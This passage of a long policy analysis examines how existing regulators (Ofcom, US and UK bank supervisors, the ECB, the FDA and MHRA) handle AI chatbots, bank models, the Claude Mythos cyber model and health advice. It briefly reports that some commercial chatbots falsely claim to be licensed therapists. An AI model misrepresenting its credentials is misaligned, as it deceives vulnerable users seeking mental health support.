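The government said in February that the new measures would ensure "the Act keeps up with rapidly evolving harms". The new law came less than four months after Ofcom first contacted X, which is fast for a statute and much faster than Ofcom can amend a code. Ministers' new power covers any internet service that can produce AI-generated content, so they should be able to bring the next kind of product under the rules without another Act.

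The opposing case starts from the need for a new law. Ofcom understood the problem, had published an explanation of it, and was willing to act against Grok. But even an excellent code for private chatbots would have bound nobody, because the Act imposed no duties on their providers. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*, a member of the Lords urges the government not to play "belated catch-up" as it had with earlier internet technology. The law then changed only after a scandal, and with a suitable bill already in Parliament.

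Of the two, the second case has more support so far. Parliament acted quickly, but it only gave permission to write rules, and a year after the warning no private chatbot was subject to a new duty. Australia's Act has a catch-all category, designated internet services, so its regulator could apply existing powers to chatbots that nobody had thought of when the law passed. The UK's list of service types had no such category, so the delay is not a weakness of codes as such.

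The broad power also has drawbacks. Parliament can normally accept or reject regulations but can't amend them, so members will have less say over the duties of AI services than they had over those of social networks. Lauro Fava of the law firm Pinsent Masons expects chatbots to need tailored rules, which would add complexity to a law that is already too prescriptive. Some existing measures would not suit chatbots. For example, matching images against a database of known material does little to detect newly generated ones.

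The planned extension also covers only illegal content. Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws* objects that chatbots can produce dangerous material that is not illegal, such as encouragement to suicide or self-harm. But DCMS lists content that encourages suicide among the illegal content it wants to stop. One likely reason for the disagreement is that encouraging suicide is a crime only if somebody intends it, and the law does not recognise a chatbot's intentions. Whether a chatbot's reply counts as illegal may therefore depend on how the regulations treat a message with no human author.

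The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 could fill part of this gap for children. It lets ministers restrict children's access to online services or to particular features. The government had consulted on minimum ages and time limits for chatbots, and must lay any regulations it decides on before Parliament within about a year of the Act.

Like Australia's new duty, the extended regime would apply to the service, not the model behind it. It would therefore fall mainly on the firm that runs a companion app, and would probably not cover a model that a developer uses only internally. The harms ministers name are sexual images, fraud, terrorist content and encouragement of suicide and self-harm, and do not include a model's ability to hack into computers.

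## Bank supervisors' rules on models and AI suppliers

Ofcom could not investigate the private Grok service for making illegal images because the Online Safety Act had no category for it. Bank supervisors seldom face that obstacle because they can ask about any technology a bank relies on. Their difficulty is with AI developers, because most are not banks.

Supervisors also started with guidance on something close to AI, the statistical models that banks have long used to decide who gets a loan, price products and spot fraud. A faulty model can make thousands of bad decisions before anyone notices, a danger supervisors call model risk. They expect a bank to list, test and monitor the models it relies on, a practice known as model risk management.

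### What a bank does with a model

The US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the best-known guidance, SR 11-7, in April 2011. According to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a third agency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which keeps the main steps. The text appears in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. A bank that scores loan applicants with a model would do roughly the following:

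1. It enters the model in an inventory, with enough detail to understand its risks.
2. It ranks the model by its purpose and by how much business depends on it. A model behind most of the bank's mortgages deserves more scrutiny than one that forecasts demand for cash.
3. It validates the model, normally before first use. Reviewers examine the design, assumptions and data, and compare the model's predictions with what happened, such as how many "safe" borrowers later defaulted.
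4. It monitors the model in use, because customers and the economy change, and adjusts or rebuilds it if performance falls too far.
5. It keeps records throughout and makes particular people responsible for each stage.

The guidance calls the reviewers' job "effective challenge". They need the expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them, and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed.

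Britain's equivalent is SS1/23, a supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. The PRA published it in May 2023, and it took effect a year later. Its five principles cover identifying and ranking models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and limiting the damage from models with known weaknesses. The PRA expects each bank to make a senior manager accountable for its whole system of managing models. The statement applies only to banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models, which leaves out many smaller banks.

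The American definition of a model requires a method that produces "quantitative estimates", while the British one includes systems whose output is not a number. A language model that drafts the reasons for refusing a loan therefore fits the British definition more easily.

### Validating a model that somebody else trained

The American guidance accepts that a supplier may not hand over its code, data or methods, but it still describes understanding the product's design, development data and performance as sound practice. A bank can do this for a credit score it buys, since the supplier can describe the inputs and the loans used to build the score. It is harder for the bank in the earlier example, which uses a general-purpose model on loan applications. A large language model has billions of internal values, fitted to a vast collection of text that the developer usually keeps secret. Even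 if the bank saw all the text, it could not work out from it why the model described one applicant's income as unstable.

Comparing predictions with outcomes is also harder. A bank can check a repayment prediction against whether the borrower repays, but nothing happens later to show whether a summary of someone's bank statements was fair. The bank has to have staff grade samples, or use another model to grade them and validate that model too. The answers can also change with the wording of the instructions, so good results with one set may not hold for another.

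Monitoring depends on the bank knowing when its model has changed. But a developer can update a model behind the interface or withdraw an old version, so the bank may no longer be using the model it validated. The American guidance also advises extra analysis before a bank extends a model to a new use. Staff can put a general-purpose model to a new use just by typing a different request.

The bank can still validate the complete arrangement (the model, the instructions and the human reviewer) by testing it on old loan files with known results. It can also fix the model's version by contract and limit the model to drafting. The American guidance allows for this kind of approach, since it says that comparison with other models may be more practical than examining a model's theory. Such tests can give a good estimate of ordinary errors on a narrow task, but they provide much less information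 about rare failures or about what an AI agent would do with access to the payment system.

Each bank also tests alone. The guidance asks a bank to consider risks that its own models share, such as those from common data. If fifty banks use the same developer's model, one mistake could affect all of them at once, and none of their inventories would show this shared risk. Third-party AI already makes up 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms, according to a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how British financial firms treat customers (Wraight, 2026).

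### What the American agencies left out

SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) or AI agents. The only reason given, in a footnote, is that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other machine-learning systems, such as a fraud detector that only gives each payment a score, remain covered. For systems outside the guidance, the agencies tell banks to let their own risk management and governance determine the controls. The agencies promised to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". Almost three months later, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned.

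There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. Detailed guidance on AI agents written in April 2026 might have been out of date by the autumn, and applying a procedure designed for credit scores to chatbots could produce much paperwork and little safety. But banks were not going to wait for guidance. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the agencies for leaving bankers to work out the concerns about AI agents for themselves. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general want Congress to go in the opposite direction from the agencies.

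The revision also weakened the guidance for the models it does cover. The agencies state that they will not criticize a bank for departing from it, although they may still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or to "unsafe or unsound practices". They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their suppliers had relied heavily on the old version.

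The agencies cite "industry feedback" among their reasons for the change, and most of the changes loosen the guidance. That is consistent with capture, but an administration that favours lighter regulation would probably have made similar changes without lobbying. The loosening also went beyond models. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators in October to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank, because the policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

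Bank examinations are confidential, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how far supervisors enforce any of this. Supervisors did pay attention to generative AI after April, however. By June, examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework to work from (OCC, 2026), which it announced in OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the US administration's new name for all AI, including ordinary systems. The framework mainly covers the generative systems and agents that the April guidance left out. Its sixteen components include permitted uses, human oversight, cybersecurity, testing and suppliers.

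The main idea of the OCC's framework is that controls should depend on what could go wrong, not on how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. The OCC says it used AI to help prepare the framework, which it intends to update regularly.

The framework came six and a half months after the agencies said the subject was moving too fast for guidance. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that it does not establish supervisory expectations for banks, which makes it very weak. American examiners therefore have a list of questions about generative AI with no agreed right answers. Banks that expect the same examiners back next year will probably still prepare answers.

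### British principles and the Treasury Committee

The UK has made reliance on existing regulators its national policy. In March 2023 the government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, with five principles for every regulator to apply within its own field: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to contest decisions. The government created no AI regulator and did not put the principles into statute. The argument for this is much the same as the Productivity Commission's in Australia, that existing regulators are already responsible for most harms.

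The PRA would apply the principles through its supervision of banks' soundness, and the FCA through its rules on the treatment of customers. One of those rules, the Consumer Duty, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for ordinary customers. It applies whether the customer deals with a person or a program.

Members of Parliament doubted that this was enough. The House of Commons Treasury Committee opened an inquiry on 3 February 2025 and received 84 written submissions, plus letters from six large AI and cloud companies, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). In its report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (20 January 2026), the committee accused the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury of a "wait and see" approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm.

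SCL's *Treasury Committee says AI in financial services risk harms* (2026) lists the potential harms to consumers that worried the committee: decisions that nobody can explain, the exclusion of disadvantaged customers, more fraud, and unregulated financial advice from services such as ChatGPT. The list does not show how common any of them is. Unregulated advice is the most awkward of these for the British approach, because someone who asks a chatbot where to put their savings may not be dealing with a financial firm that the FCA can supervise.

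The inquiry also heard complaints from firms that unclear rules were having a "chilling effect" on their use of the most advanced AI, as The Stack's *Is regulatory opacity chilling AI adoption in financial services* reports. David Geale, an executive director of the FCA, answered that the rules already put individuals "on the hook" for harm that AI causes to consumers. He was referring to the British practice of making named senior managers personally responsible for parts of a firm.

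A manager may know that she is responsible for the bank's AI but not know what a regulator would accept as reasonable care over a model she can't inspect. Firms that ask for clarity may also be hoping for a kind of safe harbour, a list of steps that protects them from blame.

The committee made three main demands:

- The Bank and the FCA should run stress tests for AI, in which firms rehearse a market shock set off by automated systems.
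- By the end of 2026 the FCA should publish guidance on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how well senior managers need to understand the systems they oversee.
- By the end of 2026 the Treasury should designate the major AI and cloud providers under a new regime for critical suppliers.

Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026) covers the stress tests and the guidance. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* gives the designation deadline. The Treasury has done about half of what the committee wanted on designation, since it has designated cloud providers but not the companies that specialise in AI.

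### Supervising the suppliers

A critical third party is a supplier whose failure could hurt many financial firms at once. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had monitored this risk since 2017, and in 2021 it concluded that banks' growing reliance on a few cloud companies could threaten financial stability unless regulators oversaw those companies more directly. HM Treasury (2024) traces the critical third parties regime to that conclusion. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 created the power to oversee these suppliers.

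HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026) dates the start of the regime to 1 January 2025 and the first designations to July 2026. The designations therefore came eighteen months after the regime began and about five years after the warning. In October 2025, before the first designations, a large cloud outage disrupted numerous financial firms.

The Treasury decides which suppliers to designate, after consulting the supplier and the regulators. According to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, the legal test is whether the Treasury thinks that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services to financial firms could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it.

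A designated supplier must follow six fundamental rules, which Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* compares with the high-level principles for regulated financial firms. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA supervise it jointly. They can demand information from it, direct it to act, censure it publicly and, as a last resort, restrict the services it provides to financial firms. Bank supervisors' guidance on models cannot provide such direct powers over a technology company.

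The Treasury's first four designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026. They cover the European or British companies through which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle sell cloud services (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which sell investment systems, market data, payment technology and similar services, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026).

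Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the designated companies. Google, Microsoft and Amazon do develop AI models, and their cloud businesses sell access to models, including other companies'. But supervision applies only to the services that the authorities consider systemic. If many British banks came to depend on a model they reached through one of these clouds, the regulators could perhaps treat that access as a systemic service. The model's developer, if it is a separate company, would remain outside the regime.

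The Treasury could designate an AI developer without a new Act if the legal test were met. Beyond The Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026) summarises a letter in which the minister, Rachel Blake, expected only a small number of designations. The law sets no maximum, though, and the survey figure on third-party AI suggests the case for adding a developer is getting stronger.

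Suppose the Treasury designated the developer of the general-purpose model in the earlier example. If the model went offline for two days and dozens of banks could not process loans, the regulators could ask why and require the developer to make and rehearse plans for outages. They might also be able to act if an update suddenly broke the banks' systems.

If the model instead worked without interruption but gave slightly worse assessments to applicants from one ethnic group, the regime would offer little help, because it covers the resilience of services. Blake's letter also says that designation implies no judgement on a service's quality, security or reliability, and that banks keep their own responsibilities. Someone would have to find the bias in each bank separately. If the developer built a much more dangerous model and used it only internally, it would not be providing a service to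 financial firms, so the regulators would have little basis to act unless the model put the developer's other services at risk.

### The response to Claude Mythos

In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company restricted access to it. Banks had particular reason to worry because many of them run old systems that are difficult to repair. The case was unusual for supervisors because an outside attacker could use such a model against a bank that had never bought any AI.

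The Bank of England responded to Anthropic's Mythos model within days. On 13 April it was planning to discuss the model with financial firms, government and the National Cyber Security Centre through two industry groups (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks*, 2026). The next day its governor, Andrew Bailey, said that central banks and regulators had to understand the implications quickly (Reuters, *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model*, 2026).

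The main group met on 22 April and declared the industry "prepared", according to Bloomberg Law's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). The Bank acted quickly and needed no legal power to do so. But the group's members were judging their own readiness, barely two weeks after first hearing of the model.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest euro area banks, began more slowly. In April its supervisors were gathering information to question banks about their preparations (Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model* (2026)). They planned to do this through their regular contacts with bank staff, while the Americans had called a special meeting with top management (Reuters' *ECB to warn banks about risks from Anthropic AI's new model* (2026)).

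Large US banks had early access to Mythos and were hurrying to fix scores of weaknesses by May, while their euro area competitors could not use it. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory arm, said in an interview that lack of access was "not an excuse for inaction" by euro area banks, according to Aaj News' *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026).

The ECB then took the firmest step of the three. On 7 July its chief supervisor, Claudia Buch, wrote to the heads of 110 banks, telling them to prioritise protecting internet-facing systems and to submit a plan by 31 October for dealing with AI-enabled attacks. The figure of 110 comes from MPA's *Lenders given stark AI warning by regulators*. The Reuters journalist Francesco Canepa contrasts the letter with the softer tone the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England took the same day.

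The letter rested on the Digital Operational Resilience Act, an EU law that already required financial firms to manage the risks in their technology, as Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026) explains. The UK Parliament had to pass a law before ministers could bring private chatbots under Ofcom's rules, but the ECB needed no new law because a general duty to keep systems secure covers an attack by any means, including a model that did not exist when the law passed. Even so, almost three months passed between the announcement of Mythos and the letter, and the banks had nearly four more months to write their plans. A supervisor can count the plans that arrive on time, but must inspect a bank to find out whether it has repaired anything.

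Two other EU bodies took the same position. The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, warned that such models let criminals automate sophisticated attacks cheaply, while regulation, outdated systems and late software updates slow banks down. Supervisors' own demands for careful testing can delay urgent repairs. The European Supervisory Authorities, which coordinate national regulators, promised to clarify what they expect under the existing rules. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026) describes that work.

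In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cited six people who said banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

The ECB could require 110 banks to defend themselves against Mythos, but it could not use its powers over banks to order Anthropic to give them the model to look for their own weaknesses. Designation under the British regime would not have solved this either. An attacker's use of a model is not a service that the developer provides to financial firms, so regulators could not have used the regime to decide who got Mythos or whether Anthropic should have built it.

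## Medical device rules and general-purpose chatbots

Bank supervisors can ask about any software a bank uses, because their authority is over the bank. Medical device regulators have authority over products, and only those that count as medical. Whether a product counts depends on its intended purpose, which American law calls its intended use. Software is a medical device if its maker presents it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, but not just because customers use it that way.

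Suppose one company sells an app that examines photographs of moles to detect melanoma. The app is a medical device, and the company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it in the United States. A second company sells a general assistant that can also examine photographs. A user uploads a picture of a mole and gets the same answer the app would give. The second company has made no medical claim, so its assistant is not a device, however many people ask it about their moles.

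Regulators work out a product's intended purpose mainly from the maker's labels, instructions and advertising. This limits the reach of device law, so a company that makes cooking thermometers doesn't need medical approval just because a parent once used one on a feverish child. It also means that a chatbot maker's duties depend on how it markets the chatbot, much as its duties under the UK's Online Safety Act can depend on whether the chatbot has a share button.

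The test gives companies a bad incentive, though. They take on the duties of a device maker if they measure how well their assistant recognises melanoma and advertise the result, but can avoid those duties if they test nothing and state that the assistant does not give medical advice.

### Which uses American law covers

American law applies the test to each software function separately. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the 21st Century Cures Act took several kinds of software out of the definition of a device. They include software for running a health facility, for keeping patient records and for encouraging a healthy lifestyle. Software that advises a health professional is also excluded if it meets certain criteria, one of which is that the professional can independently review the basis for the advice. One general-purpose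 model can therefore appear on both sides of the line:

| Use of the model | Likely position under US device law |
|---|---|
| App that detects melanoma from photographs | Device |
| App that suggests a diagnosis to a patient | Device |
| Tool that recommends treatment to a doctor, who can check the basis | Not a device if it meets the other criteria |
| Tool that writes a clinic's letters to insurers | Not a device |
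| Coach that encourages sleep and exercise | Not a device |
| General assistant that people ask about symptoms | Not treated as a device at present |

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has confirmed that some voice tools are not medical devices if they are meant only to transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. In the earlier clinic example, device law would then not cover the note-taking but would probably cover the suggested diagnoses.

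Companies plan around the limits of FDA regulation. The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for instance by sticking to administrative work. In 2024, the glucose-sensor company Dexcom added a generative AI feature that gives users personalised wellness recommendations, and said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA first.

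### Approving changes in advance

Where the FDA does have authority, it has adapted to AI. It used to assess a device once and generally expected a new application when the device changed. That suits a hip implant, but the makers of AI software want to retrain it on new data. The FDA now lets a company describe future changes in its first application, in a predetermined change control plan, and approves them together with the device.

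Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans, and it knows that hospitals will soon buy a new type of scanner. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the company's plan describe the retraining on images from the new scanner, the tests that the retrained version must pass, and the effect the change could have on patients. Once the FDA authorises the device with its plan, the company can make that change without another application, but it would need a new application before the software could look for tumours. The guidance explains which changes still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

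The FDA proposed predetermined change control plans in 2019, and Congress wrote them into law in 2022. King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024) dates the draft guidance to April 2023 and the final version to 4 December 2024. The FDA issued the current version in August 2025. Although more than five years passed between the proposal and the final guidance, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the first plans emerged as early as 2020, before the FDA had either the explicit power or the guidance. A regulator that reviews applications one at a time can try out a rule before writing it down, which a body that only writes codes cannot do.

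However, research cited in Laurent (2026), *FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways*, found that few companies used the scheme for devices authorised between 2023 and 2025, and could not identify what was holding the others back.

The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries on 5 September 2026, by Laurent's count, though the agency warns that the list is not comprehensive. Mesko, in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counts 1,230 in radiology and 335 authorised in 2025, more than in any other year. About 96% reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale.

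Authorisation is weaker evidence that a device improves patients' health than the word suggests. Laurent cites an analysis of 1,357 AI devices, only three of which had been evaluated on outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or hospital readmission. The rest may well be accurate, but a device can read scans accurately without helping patients live longer.

### No generative device yet

According to Mesko, none of the 1,614 devices uses generative AI. The FDA has given several generative AI products "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review but does not permit their sale. One is an application for patients from RecovryAI, and two others draft reports on chest X-rays. The FDA also runs a pilot that lets companies collect real-world data without authorisation. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone.

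On 18 August 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT appeared, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in devices. It suggests ranking each function separately on how independently the software acts and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. A tool that explains a test result would rank low on independence, and one that orders drugs by itself would rank high.

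A generative device has too many possible inputs and outputs to test them all, so the FDA is considering what it calls a competency-based assessment, which borrows from how doctors sit exams and then work under supervision. RAPS quotes the agency as saying it would adapt this approach to the practical and legal limits of device regulation. Some lawyers doubt that the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*.

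The paper also deals with devices built on another company's model. A device maker can't write a change plan for updates that the other company will decide on. The FDA would hold the device maker responsible for evaluating the finished product, and it asks how contracts and technical controls could help the maker detect updates to the model. It also proposes letting a model's developer give the FDA a confidential file describing the model, which device makers could refer to in their applications. Drug regulation has a similar arrangement for suppliers of gel capsules who want to keep their recipes secret.

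These files would give a device regulator information directly from the developer, which bank supervisors mostly lack. But they would be voluntary, and a developer that earns little from medicine has no strong reason to open one.

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is not guidance, changes no policy, and does not address whether the FDA already has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses. Covington expects formal policy to take several months or years. The paper also does not settle which generative functions are devices, which matters more to a chatbot company than anything else in it.

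Patients, providers and device companies sent in hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but adds that "device" should not include tools outside the statutory definition. The Chamber's members include developers of general-purpose models, who benefit from that reading. The statute also provides for it, so the FDA could agree without having been captured by industry. Doctors' and hospitals' groups want developers to be responsible for the safety of generative devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). They argue that developers are best placed to evaluate the tools, but such a rule would also spare the groups' own members some liability.

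### Chatbots that give health advice

Medical device rules largely don't cover the use that worries many clinicians most, which is people asking general-purpose chatbots about their health. According to company figures reported by DHInsights, Microsoft's Copilot products receive 50 million consumer health questions a day, and 230 million people a week ask OpenAI's ChatGPT about health and wellness. The FDA's entire list of AI devices has 1,614 entries.

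In November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met to discuss digital mental health devices. Experts at the meeting raised concerns about people turning to unregulated chatbots for support. William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, said that nearly a quarter of language model users in one study had used a model for mental health, and that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

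The intended-purpose test was designed for claims that a company prints on a box, so it is hard to apply to claims that a chatbot makes about itself. If a chatbot tells a user that it is a licensed therapist, but the company states in its terms that it is not, it is unclear whether the company has presented its product for treatment. A regulator could reasonably argue that a company is responsible for what its product tells customers about itself, but a court would probably have to settle the question.

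The FDA has not followed the meeting with rules for such chatbots. It plans guidance on the clinical evidence for digital mental health devices, but its parent department did not directly answer MedTech Dive's question about a specific policy on generative AI in mental health. The agency has also updated its guidance on wellness products and on software that supports clinical decisions, an approach the Congressional Research Service describes as somewhat deregulatory. The wellness exemption matters most to chatbot companies, and in Levy Friedman's view the FDA has loosened it while still treating software that counts as a device as it did before.

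AI companies have moved further into health in the same period. Early in 2026, OpenAI invited consumers to upload their medical records to ChatGPT. *AMA calls for regulatory crackdown on chatbots, wellness AI* (Aguilar, 2026) reports that in April the company launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free version for searching medical evidence, writing to insurers and summarising patient records. Insurance letters look like the administrative work that the Cures Act excludes. Inviting patients to upload records is harder to classify, because the company is now encouraging a health use rather than merely tolerating it. Helping someone understand a blood test may not be diagnosis, but the user may well ask for a diagnosis next.

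The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, has called for tougher regulation of chatbots and wellness AI. Doctors see the harm when a patient follows bad advice. They also compete with chatbots' free advice, and Stigler would expect an established profession to ask the state to restrain a newcomer. Doctors may have both motives, so evidence on how chatbots affect patients matters more than who is asking for regulation.

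### What the studies found

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers et al., 2023) tested ChatGPT on 195 questions that people had posted to a public forum where doctors reply. Health professionals, who were not told which answers were which, preferred ChatGPT's to the doctors' in 79% of evaluations. However, ChatGPT's answers were about four times as long, and busy volunteers on a forum are a weak comparison. The study also did not measure whether patients were better off.

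Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, tested the users as well as the models. They gave 1,298 British participants descriptions of medical situations and asked what the condition might be and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a GP. They randomly assigned participants to use either one of three language models or any source they liked.

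| Who answered | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

Participants with a chatbot did no better than those without one. The model had much of the knowledge, but it didn't reach participants, partly because they left out important details. DHInsights similarly concludes from recent research that people struggle to interpret chatbots' answers.

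The scenarios were invented, and someone with real chest pain may describe it more carefully than a paid volunteer describes imaginary pain. The trial also used models from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. But the models' medical knowledge was not the main limit in this trial, so better knowledge alone may not close the gap, though a model that asked better questions might.

This bears directly on the FDA's competency idea. These three models would have scored well at recognising conditions if they had been examined alone, yet the people using them would have gained nothing. An assessment of a chatbot for patients would therefore have to include patients using it.

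EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots* reports that ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, has put consumers' use of chatbots for health on its list of health technology hazards. The list reflects expert judgement, not a count of injuries. OpenAI reports that most health conversations on ChatGPT happen outside clinic hours, and that users in underserved rural areas send nearly 600,000 health messages a week. These are the company's own figures, and they measure demand, not benefit. Still, for someone with a sick child at night, the alternative to a chatbot may be a search engine.

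### Reviews in Australia and Britain

Two governments have asked whether existing health law is enough to govern AI. The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing reviewed the laws it administers and published the results in *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025). Officials checked six groups of statutes, covering matters such as Medicare payments, electronic health records and aged care, for places where AI would cause problems. They also held meetings and webinars and received 69 formal written submissions. The review left out the Therapeutic Goods Act, which contains the medical device rules, because the Act's regulator was running its own review.

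The department reached seven findings:

1. Its own laws can mostly accommodate AI with minor and technical amendments, but some health products fall outside device regulation.
2. Health care needs national leadership on AI policy.
3. Clinics and hospitals lack good guidance on choosing, testing and monitoring AI.
4. Patients and clinicians need a trusted source of information about AI products.
5. There is too little evidence of AI's benefits, and no agreed way to measure them.
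6. The rules on patient data and consent need to be clearer and stronger.
7. Incentives could encourage companies to build good products suited to Australians.

Some of the amendments described as "technical" raise substantive issues. Certain secrecy offences apply only to disclosures to or by a person, so entering a patient's file into an AI model might not be covered. Medicare pays for services "rendered by a practitioner", a requirement that protects patients from overuse of AI now but could block useful tools later.

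The department said that medical scribes (software that writes up consultations) and some wearable products fall outside the device regulator's scope. It suggested that economy-wide safeguards could extend device-style checks to them, both before and after sale. The government was then considering such safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, but in its National AI Plan of December 2025 it chose to rely mainly on existing laws, which leaves the gap open. In submissions to the review, over 55% of those who answered the question wanted special treatment for generative AI, although the 69 respondents were self-selected and so are not a representative sample of Australians.

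In September 2025, Britain's MHRA set up an independent commission to review device law. It reported on 10 September 2026 after hearing from more than 12,000 people. Under its main proposal, described in MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), a new AI device would start under close supervision with tight limits, and would gain fuller authorisation by performing well with real patients. The commission also wants continuous monitoring, public information on each device's safety record, and stronger enforcement powers, including fines.

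The commission's recommendation to update the definition of a medical device is more relevant to chatbots, because it is meant to make clearer when software falls under the rules. The commission also found that many makers of AI software place their own products in the lowest risk class, Class I, which leaves regulators with a limited understanding of the dangers. The commissioners had discussed oversight of AI sold directly to consumers, according to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *National AI Commission 3rd meeting public minutes*. These proposals are not yet law, and a cross-government response is promised at a later date in MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026).

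### Could device law cover general assistants?

Gilbert and colleagues stated their position in the title of a 2023 article, *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices*. Critics usually reply that this would be unworkable, and much of their objection is right.

A general assistant answers questions about every disease. The FDA's usual route to market requires an equivalent product already on sale, and none exists. A change control plan must list changes in advance, but a new version of a general model changes its answers on every topic at once. If a company became a device maker merely by knowing that people ask its product about symptoms, search engines would qualify too. A developer facing device rules might also make its assistant refuse health questions, which would push people towards models they can download and run without safeguards.

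These objections to approving the whole assistant before release apply much less strongly to narrower duties. American device law already works function by function, so a regulator could regulate only a feature that the company promotes for health, such as one that reads medical records. It could also require companies to report serious harm and to monitor how their health answers perform after each update. Neither duty would require testing every possible conversation, and the large companies already count the health questions users ask.

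Borderline cases would remain, and companies would still design around whatever line the regulator drew. But a line based on what a company builds and promotes is harder to avoid than one that depends on its disclaimers.

The FDA's existing powers would probably cover a chatbot feature promoted for diagnosis. The agency could not impose reporting duties on an assistant that is not a device, because it has no authority over such products. Congress has told the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to monitor AI devices after they go on sale. That request covers only devices, so it would not give the FDA authority over the assistants most people consult.

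## Existing law and an OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

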